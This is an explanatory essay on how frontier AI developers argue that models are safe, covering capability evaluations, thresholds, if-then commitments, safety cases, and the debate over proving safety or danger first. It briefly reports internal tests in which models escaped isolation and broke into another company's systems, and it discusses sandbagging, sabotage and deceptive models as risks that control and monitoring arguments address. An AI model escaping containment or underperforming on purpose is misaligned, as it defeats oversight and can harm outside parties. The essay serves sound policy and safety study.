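# Can frontier AI developers show that a model is safe, and what follows when neither safety nor danger can be shown?

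## What it would mean to show that a model is safe

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has yet reached. Since 2023 these companies have tied some of their decisions about new models to tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computer systems. The hope was that a model would clearly either fall well short of the dangerous level, in which case the company could go ahead, or reach it, in which case the company would have to add protection first. Some recent models perform too well for anyone to argue with confidence that the risk is low, but their results don't prove that it is high. People who work on AI safety disagree about what a developer should do in that situation, and much of the disagreement is about what it would take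 to show that a model is safe.

Showing that an AI model is safe is harder than showing that most machines are, because nobody writes down a model's abilities in advance, whereas an aircraft maker builds to a specification. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out, a language model gets its abilities from training on enormous amounts of text with a simple goal, such as predicting the next word, and its developer discovers them only afterwards.

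### What a developer decides

A developer has to consider whether a model is safe when deciding whether to train it further, whether to use it inside the company, and whether to release it. Release gets the most attention because it gives many people outside the company access to the model, and some of them will try to misuse it. But a company may use a model for its own AI research well before release, and a model can cause harm even earlier, during testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes internal tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

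OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the next level, "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI judges its own models under this process. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, its top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight.

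In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, in *Path to Astra*. The company concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts.

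### Capability evaluations and thresholds

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the testers prompt, equip and train it to perform as well as possible. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes an ideal evaluation for biological weapons, which nobody could run. Testers would give determined people with no relevant expertise the model, basic equipment, and some time and money, and ask them to make and release a weapon. They would then compare this group's success with that of a similar group working without the model. The difference is the model's uplift.

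Real tests fall short of this. Researchers can have volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute for the pathogen, but such studies are expensive and slow. As of 2024, testers far more often just asked the model questions about biology or chemistry. They deliberately made these tests easier than building a weapon so that a poor score would be evidence of safety, since a model that cannot answer an expert's questions can hardly replace the expert. A good score is much weaker evidence of danger, because plenty of people could pass a biology exam and still fail at laboratory work.

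Scores can also understate or overstate a model's ability. A model may do badly only because the testers prompted it poorly or left out a useful tool, so they have to work to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. It may also do well because its training data contained similar questions and it memorised the answers.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are necessary. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has collected developers' wordings of these thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025). As of that update, Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. OpenAI's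 "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats was the ability to give a novice "meaningful" help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could offer.

Neither wording puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful", so someone at the company has to use judgement to turn test scores into a yes or no, and two careful people could disagree about the same scores. Two other developers, xAI and Magic, rely more on numerical benchmarks. That removes the vagueness, but it is still unclear how closely a high benchmark score is related to the danger.

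### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment turns a capability threshold into an obligation. It is a promise of the form "if a model reaches this capability, we will put these safeguards in place or stop". In the Carnegie Endowment's example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer of such a model must release it only in a form from which even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer must also keep the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them may be able to undo its training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model or even store it.

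Anthropic (2023) published the first policy making commitments of this kind on 19 September 2023. It called the policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, and credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with the idea. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic put its models at the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that show low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic left level 4 and above to be defined later. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

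METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's announcement, set out the general case for such policies. Part of their appeal was political. Development would halt only if dangerous abilities appeared, so people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry could both support them, since each side expected the tests to prove it right. METR added a condition in parentheses, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate", and the dispute about unclear test results grows out of that condition.

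OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, nine with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development. Legislators also adopted parts of the approach. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

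### Safety cases

If-then commitments specify what a developer should do when a model crosses a line, but they don't show why a model below the line is safe. For that, AI researchers have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries where failure can kill people adopted them later. Typically the developer writes the case, a reviewer (ideally an independent one) checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. The system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

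Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts and sketch each one for an imaginary model:

- The objectives state what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, the chance that the model causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year.
- The arguments break that objective into smaller claims which, if they are all true, together imply that the model meets it.
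- The evidence supports the smaller claims, and might include test results, the judgement of outside experts, and reports from people who tried to make the model misbehave.
- The scope fixes the conditions under which the case holds: which model, who can use it and how, and with what safeguards. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, after which the developer has to write a new case.

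Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, offer 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the whole time a system is in use. If that time is a year, their figure is ten thousand times higher than the one in ten million in the objectives. Both figures are only illustrations, but the gap gives an idea of how far the field is from agreeing on how safe is safe enough. It is also hard to see how any present-day test of a model could tell a risk of one in ten million from a risk of one in ten thousand.

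Clymer and colleagues also sort the arguments that a developer could use into four kinds:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if someone wanted it to.
- Control: the model might be able to cause one if left to itself, but monitoring and other restrictions around it prevent that.
- Trustworthiness: the model is able to cause great harm, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
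- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers vouch for the model's safety.

They expect developers to rely on these roughly in that order as models grow stronger. Buhl and colleagues think early safety cases will mostly rest on inability, because capability evaluations already supply much of the evidence. An inability argument no longer works once a model can do the dangerous thing. The stakes will be higher by then, and the developer will have to argue from control or trustworthiness. As of 2024, nobody had well-established methods for supporting such arguments.

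Some safety engineers think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for AI mostly concern the moment of release, when they ought to cover a system's whole life. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the case. This objection seems right, though incomplete. A developer can certainly choose its training data and methods with danger in mind, but, as Lee and colleagues describe, even a careful developer does not know what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

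### Three possible verdicts

Someone who finds a wild mushroom may want to know whether it is safe to eat. If it matches the death cap in every detail, she has shown that it is dangerous. If she identifies it as a common edible species with no poisonous lookalikes, and an experienced forager agrees, she has about as strong a case for safety as she could get. But if she can only narrow it down to two species with her field guide, one delicious and one deadly, she can't show that it is either safe or dangerous.

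A developer that tests a model may show that it is dangerous, show that it is safe, or show neither. If it shows neither, it still doesn't know whether the model is safe, though people easily mistake this for a finding of moderate risk. Similarly, a forager who can't identify a mushroom doesn't know whether it is edible or deadly, and her uncertainty is not evidence that it is mildly poisonous.

Anthropic calls this position the "zone of ambiguity" and gives biological weapons as its example. By February 2026 its models were passing most of the quick and easy tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk from a given model was low. But passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high, because making a weapon is harder than passing the tests.

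Safety cases and if-then commitments set opposite defaults for a developer that can show neither safety nor danger. Under the rules of a safety case, the developer cannot deploy the model. An if-then commitment, read literally, binds the developer only when the model *has* the capability, so a developer that cannot tell has no clear duty. The people who designed these commitments anticipated this problem. METR wanted developers to name the observations that would indicate that continuing "strongly might be" unsafe, and Carnegie Endowment's primer recommends a buffer, so that safeguards start when tests suggest that the capability is near. Anthropic took a similar approach when it put stronger safeguards on models that might have crossed a threshold. This works well enough while the safeguards are not too burdensome, but it is much harder to say what a buffer should trigger when the next step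 is to stop.

There are several proposals for deciding when a developer may proceed with a model. One is to keep relying on capability tests, but improve them, set the thresholds early enough to leave a margin, and use the results to decide when a developer must add safeguards or stop. A stricter proposal requires proof of safety, so a developer may not proceed without a convincing safety case, and any doubt counts against the model. Another requires proof of danger, so a developer may proceed unless someone has shown that the model is likely to cause serious harm. Anthropic's policy since 2026 suggests a different approach, in which the developer proceeds on its own judgement but publishes a risk report that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains the reasoning, so that outsiders can dispute it.

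The remaining answer is for all developers to slow down together, on the ground that no company can resolve the matter alone. OpenAI endorsed a version of this in October 2026 under the heading "pacing the frontier". It called for the leading companies to act together, and for governments to change the companies' incentives and help them monitor one another, so that safety work can keep up with capabilities. Pacing in this sense limits how fast capabilities advance without halting development.

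## The case for letting capability tests decide

Nine of the twelve safety policies that METR had counted by December 2025 include capability thresholds, so companies have more experience with this approach than with any of its rivals. The main argument for it is that safeguards are expensive and many models don't need them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring system needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. It makes little sense to use that much on a model that couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made the more general point that saving the strictest safeguards for the most dangerous models can protect the public without needlessly delaying the rest.

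A threshold also commits a company before it has a strong reason to go easy on itself. When a developer has just spent a great deal of money training a model and a competitor is about to release something similar, its managers will want to interpret the test results favorably. If the company wrote down a year earlier what level of ability would worry it, employees and outsiders can hold it to that. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, warns that decisions about safeguards may become ad hoc without thresholds set in advance. Safeguards against biological or cyber misuse can also take a long time to build, so a developer needs to know early which ones it will need.

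The Forum also argues that testing capability is a compromise between estimating risk and measuring computing power. Developers want to know the risk, such as the yearly chance that their model contributes to a mass killing. Aviation regulators can limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have plenty of data and understand how aircraft fail, but AI developers have nothing comparable. They could instead limit the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed to train a dangerous model. Capability is a better indicator of danger than computing power, and testers can measure it without estimating how many people would misuse the model.

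### An inability argument, step by step

While a model is below a threshold, the developer justifies going ahead with an inability argument, which holds that the model isn't capable enough to cause unacceptable harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could build one for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to make a similar argument before keeping a model under its ordinary safeguards.

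The developer begins with a threat scenario, which consists of an attacker, a way of doing harm, and a target. In the template's main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as the water supply. This attacker might be a data analyst who knows little or nothing about security and has several weeks and up to $1,000. The next most skilled attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice", has the same budget but one to three years of professional experience. The model is dangerous in this scenario if it lets the analyst do as well as the apprentice.

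Goemans and colleagues think a developer should test at least the easiest scenarios. If the model can't help with the attacks that demand the least skill, it probably can't help with harder ones. But a model might be useless to a data analyst, who can't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, and still save an expert weeks of work. Anthropic's policy was stricter and required the company to make a compelling case that no untested scenario carried substantial risk.

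Next, the developer works out the steps the attacker has to complete. The analyst must find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it, and if the model can't help enough with one of these steps, the attack fails there. Nobody can test this on a real water company, so the developer needs proxy tasks, which are safe exercises on which a model's score should track its ability to do the real thing. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden string from a target system and a computer can check whether it succeeded. One set of exercises covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them.

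A score means little without a human comparison. Ideally, the developer gives the same exercises to non-experts and apprentices who have only a search engine. Goemans and colleagues don't give scores, so suppose that apprentices solve 40 percent of the exercises and non-experts solve 15 percent. If non-experts who use the model solve 20 percent, it has helped them a little but has not brought them up to the apprentices' level. The developer should also test the model working by itself, because an attacker with some technical skill could set it up as an agent that does better than a person asking it for advice.

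The 20 percent might understate the model's ability, so the testers also have to try hard to elicit its best performance. They try better prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on worked solutions. They stop when the model no longer fails for silly reasons and more effort brings little improvement. Under Anthropic's policy, testers also had to assume that an attacker might trick the model into ignoring its safety training or steal its weights, so they tested versions without refusal training. A model could in principle do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for 2024 models and suggested further training on correct solutions as a partial check.

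Even thorough testers only find out what a model can do with the methods available at the time. Users will discover better prompts and tools after release, so the developer needs a safety margin. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold without "surprising advances" in widely accessible methods, and to forecast how much its scores would rise before the next round of tests. In the invented example, a score of 20 percent leaves a wide margin below the apprentices' 40, but a few months of better prompting might raise a score of 36 percent to 40.

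If all these claims hold, the developer can conclude that the model poses no unacceptable risk in this scenario, and then repeat the argument for other scenarios. It cannot make this argument for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline quickly. That plan fails if the developer has published the weights, because other people will have copies.

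The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities. If an argument needs six claims, and the developer is 95 percent sure of each, independently of the others, it can be only about 74 percent sure that all six are true. If any of them is false, the argument has failed to rule out a catastrophe, though one won't necessarily follow. Goemans and colleagues also list ways in which a claim could fail. For example, testers under commercial pressure might choose exercises that the model does badly on, and a hostile government might train a stolen model on a private collection of security flaws that the testers have never seen. Outside review helps with biased testers, and lower thresholds give some protection against the hostile government.

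### Early warnings and safety margins

A developer can avoid much of this work by testing for an easier ability that a model would acquire before the dangerous one. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic did this for automated AI research by testing whether a model could complete, without help, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. If a model couldn't, Anthropic considered both of its thresholds for automated research ruled out, since a model that can't finish a day's programming couldn't replace a researcher. Once a model could, the company would start testing for the research thresholds themselves and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly ready.

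The policy also required a new round of full tests when a model had improved as much as it would from quadrupling its training compute, or when six months of better prompting and training methods had accumulated. If a model scored just below a threshold, the company could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before stronger safeguards were ready.

It is hard to know how wide these margins should be. Anthropic's original policy required it to test for danger with a sixfold buffer in scale. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, because its techniques couldn't produce confident predictions. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. The company thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly, but a margin based on smooth progress is least reliable when progress suddenly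 speeds up.

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes a system centred on early warnings. Developers would test for "precursory capabilities", the component abilities a model needs before it can do something dangerous, instead of using their own loosely worded thresholds. Standards bodies would agree on a common list of these capabilities so that outsiders could compare companies' results. Anthropic's programming test is similar, but Anthropic chose it for its own use.

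### When the tests cannot rule it out

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a rule for unclear results. If the company couldn't make the inability argument, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. It would then apply the stronger safeguards and check that the model didn't need the next level as well. Anthropic expected that it might go a long time without being able to show either that its models were close to a threshold or that they fell short of it.

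This precautionary rule settles what a plain if-then commitment leaves open by requiring the developer to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. This is much like a safety case, but the penalty for failing is milder, because the developer has to add safeguards and only has to stop if it can't. In 2025 Anthropic said that if no temporary measure was enough, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. It expected this to be rare, and has since dropped its unconditional commitment to pause.

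OpenAI applied the same kind of rule to Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after several days of tests, the company concluded it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It announced this on 7 August, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

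On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. A company that waited for proof before strengthening its safeguards would have spent those twenty-five days developing a critically dangerous model under weaker ones. The case is good evidence for the precautionary rule, at least where a developer knows which safeguards to add and can afford them.

### How three developers define their thresholds

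The leading developers all use the term "thresholds", but they mean different things by it. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* turns thresholds into recommendations for the whole industry and lists the company's own plans separately. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. For Google DeepMind, the table follows METR's account of the framework in force in December 2025.

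| Developer | What a threshold is | Areas covered | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An ability, or a way of using AI, that calls for stronger protection across the industry | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Developers should make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic has its own planned measures, but doesn't promise to meet the full recommendation alone |
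| OpenAI | High: significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. Critical: opens a new route with no ready precedent | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release, and security controls during development. Critical: safeguards during development, even without plans to release |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Level": the minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Security measures and safeguards on release, with conditions for halting release or development |

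A model can therefore reach a threshold at one company and not at another. Astra's hacking ability put it at OpenAI's highest level, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. In 2025, Anthropic listed cyberattacks among the abilities to investigate but didn't say what level of ability would require stronger safeguards.

Google DeepMind's first threshold for weapons shows how hard it is to define a capability threshold without including risk. A model reaches the threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional *expected* harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. To apply that definition, someone has to judge how likely the harm is as well as what the model can do, which brings back much of the difficulty that capability thresholds were meant to avoid.

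Anthropic writes in its 2026 policy that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. This is honest, and probably better than committing to a test that will soon be useless. But the case for fixing rules in advance is much weaker if a company fixes the wording of a threshold and decides later what counts as crossing it.

### Where the approach can fail

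Capability tests can be decisive only if the threshold is in the right place and the tests can show which side of it a model is on. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, argues that OpenAI's High cyber threshold is too high because it requires a model to *automate* attacks, when AI might make human hackers far more effective well before that. It also suggests that the consequences would be fairly limited, since small-scale misuse would probably come first and a company that keeps control of its model could withdraw it once someone noticed. This is somewhat reassuring for cyberattacks, but less so for abilities where the first misuse could be a catastrophe.

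Vague wording causes a similar problem. Pistillo collects complaints from other researchers that vague thresholds don't work as reliable triggers, and a company under commercial pressure can always pick the more convenient reading.

The tests themselves are the more serious difficulty. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's capability but not the upper limit that an inability argument needs. They regard this as a fundamental limitation of current methods that more effort won't remove. If they are right, every inability argument depends partly on a judgement that the testers tried hard enough. Few people would dispute that judgement when a model fails at even the simplest steps of an attack. It gets harder to make as the model's scores approach the threshold, where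 the decision matters most.

Anthropic reached this point with automated research. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. But it acknowledged that ruling this out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were more subjective than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, so that it would not be relying on those assessments alone.

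### A prediction from early 2025

Some researchers expected this. In early 2025 Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops ways to control untrustworthy AI systems, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, which reported the prediction, gave GPQA as an example of how quickly tests were becoming too easy. Models matched human performance on this set of graduate-level science questions, designed to be hard for AI systems, within a year of its release in 2023.

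Shlegeris was roughly right, though the arguments didn't all fail at once. Anthropic's inability argument for biological weapons had failed by February 2026. Its argument for automated research still held that month, but only with the help of those subjective assessments. OpenAI's argument for the Critical cyber level lasted longer. The company had judged that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, reached only the High level, but in August 2026 it found that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

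Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that, to replace these arguments, developers would have to go from claiming that an AI can't do dangerous things to claiming that it can't do them "given we're looking at it super hard". OpenAI made that change with Astra. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model on 3 September at the Critical level, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a system that combines training the model to behave well, isolating it during research, blocking dangerous uses, and monitoring what it does. In early 2025, Chan thought the field was "not at all" ready to rely on safeguards like these because the methods for testing them were still rudimentary.

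Inability arguments can still be useful at higher capability thresholds. For instance, a developer may concede that a model can help a novice make a known weapon but argue that it cannot help a well-funded team design a new one. This works only while a higher threshold remains, and OpenAI's framework has no cyber level above Critical. In August 2026 the company said that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

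## The cases for proving safety first and for proving danger first

A developer may no longer be able to argue that its model is incapable of serious harm, while nobody can show that the model will cause any. In that case, the developer must hold the model back if it has to prove safety, but can go ahead if a critic or regulator has to prove danger. Most people who defend one of these rules are writing about what governments should require, but a developer could also adopt either rule voluntarily.

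### The case for proving safety first

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes that developers of the most powerful AI systems give regulators positive evidence of safety, as regulators often ask makers of infant cribs to do. A regulator would list the large-scale harms it worries about and set an acceptable level of risk for each. A developer would then have to show that its work keeps every risk below its limit, and a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a biological weapon made with AI and for a widespread loss of human control, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock.

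Nuclear power and aviation already have rules like this. Designers of American nuclear reactors must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. An article in Lawfare points out that the Federal Aviation Administration must also approve a new aircraft before it takes off.

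Engineers can meet such standards because they understand how their machines fail. Wasil and colleagues treat poor understanding as itself a source of risk, and they quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Earlier shuttle flights had come back with damage that the design did not allow for. Feynman wrote that their safe return was no guarantee for the next flight unless engineers completely understood the damage. On this view, a developer has reason to worry when a model behaves strangely in testing, even if it does no harm.

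The evidence could come from how a model behaves, from its inner workings and from how the developer trained it. The developer would also have to show good security, a healthy safety culture and a plan for emergencies. In one test, the developer would look inside a hundred models that produce identical answers and try to find the ones that are deceptive. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that, as of 2024, research on the inner workings of models had not produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

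Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), compare five developers' frameworks with the standards of older industries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, published the essay, but the three write only for themselves. They complain that the companies never estimate the total risk or state how much they would accept, and instead list the dangers they can foresee and prepare for each one. They liken this to crossing a minefield with a plan only for the mines one can detect.

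Collman and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 policy as one example. Despite its rule about untested dangers, the policy left out highly persuasive models because nobody understood persuasion well enough to write commitments about it. They reply that a company could reasonably leave out a danger after showing that it is small, but not because the company doesn't understand it.

Collman and colleagues want each company to publish estimates of the total risk it is creating, the chance that its tests miss something, and the risk that remains after its safeguards. The numbers may be guesses, as long as the company explains them. The company should then either stop or explain why continuing is worth the risk. They expect that honest estimates would look terrible, since they think superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but someone with much milder worries could make the same demand.

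Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, are more concerned with conflicts of interest. Food and drug companies can't be the only judges of whether their products are safe. But when Google reported in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks, Google alone had set the level, judged whether the model had reached it and decided how to respond. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set the limits, with a margin for uncertainty, and companies to be ready to cancel a release.

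### What a numerical limit would involve

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how other industries use them. In the British nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death to a member of the public from any one plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, a common rule requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

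A regulator writing such a limit for AI would first have to decide what to count. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per year is ten times looser than the same figure per decade, and Wasil and colleagues don't specify a period for theirs. A terrorist group might need several years to make a biological weapon, so a limit that covers only harm within twelve months of a release would miss some of the danger.

The regulator would also have to choose whether to judge a model by the total risk or by the increase it causes. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer the increase when the danger would exist without the model, as with cyberattacks, but it isn't clear what to measure the increase from. If the starting point includes the risk from competitors' models, each company can justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will.

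Next, someone has to estimate the risk. For biological weapons, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the attack into stages, such as getting a pathogen, growing more of it and releasing it, and asking different experts about each stage. This makes it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate towards the company's preferred answer.

In an invented example, a group makes one serious attempt each year and must get through five independent stages, with a 10 percent chance at each. Its chance of success is 1 in 100,000. If a model raises the chance to 30 percent at two of the stages, the group's overall chance becomes 9 in 100,000. The added 8 in 100,000 is eight times the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggest, if their limit is a yearly one. But if the experts were too pessimistic, and the chance at every stage is really half as large both with and without the model, the added risk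 falls by a factor of 32, to a quarter of the limit. Few experts, if any, could rule out an error of that size, and it could determine whether the company may release the model.

AI has caused too few serious incidents for anyone to check such estimates against experience. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. Even with perfect estimates, people would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Other industries haven't agreed, and their limits on the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people range from one in a million to one in a hundred billion.

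Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and as one of several considerations when deciding about a particular model. They think numerical limits could play a larger part if the estimates become more reliable, and that regulators have the best claim to set those limits.

### The case for proving danger first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also start from the lack of reliable estimates but reach the opposite conclusion from Collman and colleagues. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that an insurer can price the risk of a car accident from many past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe. The published probabilities are personal judgements that often differ by orders of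 magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a government should restrict people on that basis, because they hold that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also think that research can settle some of the controversy. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor see catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing aims that nobody intended, as a similar case. The true risk may be zero, and they want governments to fund research to find out.

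In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they accept that precaution is sometimes justified. But they want a stronger justification when a government acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, when the burden falls on toolmakers instead of criminals, or when officials bypass the normal lawmaking process.

One reason is that restrictions also reduce safety in some ways. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and because the tools were freely available, defenders used them to fix their own systems. If a government had restricted these tools, defenders would have lost them. Restrictions also leave fewer companies in the market, so a flaw in one popular model could affect everything people have built on it. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, restrictions gain at most a few months before similar abilities are widely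 available.

Past fears also give them reason for caution. In the 1990s the US government argued that encryption would help criminals hide from the police. It restricted exports of encryption software, opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, and proposed that every encryption product include a back door for investigators. Courts and later officials undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Its developers could not have proved it safe in advance, because criminals do use it.

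Narayanan and Kapoor would prepare society for the misuse of AI models instead of restricting the models. Governments could screen orders for synthetic biological material, keep track of dangerous substances, and help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their own systems. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Others have also demanded evidence. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new kinds of regulation until researchers understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Frazier (2026) takes the strictest position in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, reserving intervention for "proven, empirical risks at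 the frontier". As support for this view, Frazier cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warns of grave dangers from AI but asks governments to intervene "as surgically as possible".

### Would the safety-first rule be a ban?

The obvious objection to requiring proof of safety is that nobody knows how to provide it. Narayanan and Kapoor think rules that depend on assessing risk in advance suit AI poorly for this reason. A developer that has to show a risk below 1 in 100,000 will fail whether its model is harmless or lethal, so the rule would block both. They also note that public alarm is widely thought to have severely held back nuclear power, which people tend to leave out when they cite the nuclear industry as an example to follow.

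Supporters of the rule have two answers. Wasil and colleagues would apply it only to the most dangerous systems, and they accept that safer methods may be slower or more expensive. They suggest that above some level of capability, a government might allow only systems whose designs come with mathematical guarantees, if researchers ever find a way to build them. Collman and colleagues think that if the industry can't meet the standards of industries with far less dangerous products, it should stop until it can, and they don't regard such a ban as an unfortunate side effect.

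Taken literally, the numerical version of the rule would ban new frontier models for now, and its supporters should defend it as a ban. Some people would welcome that, especially if it applied to every company at once. The objection is much weaker against asking companies to publish their estimates and say how much risk they are willing to accept, because any developer could do that this month, even with rough numbers.

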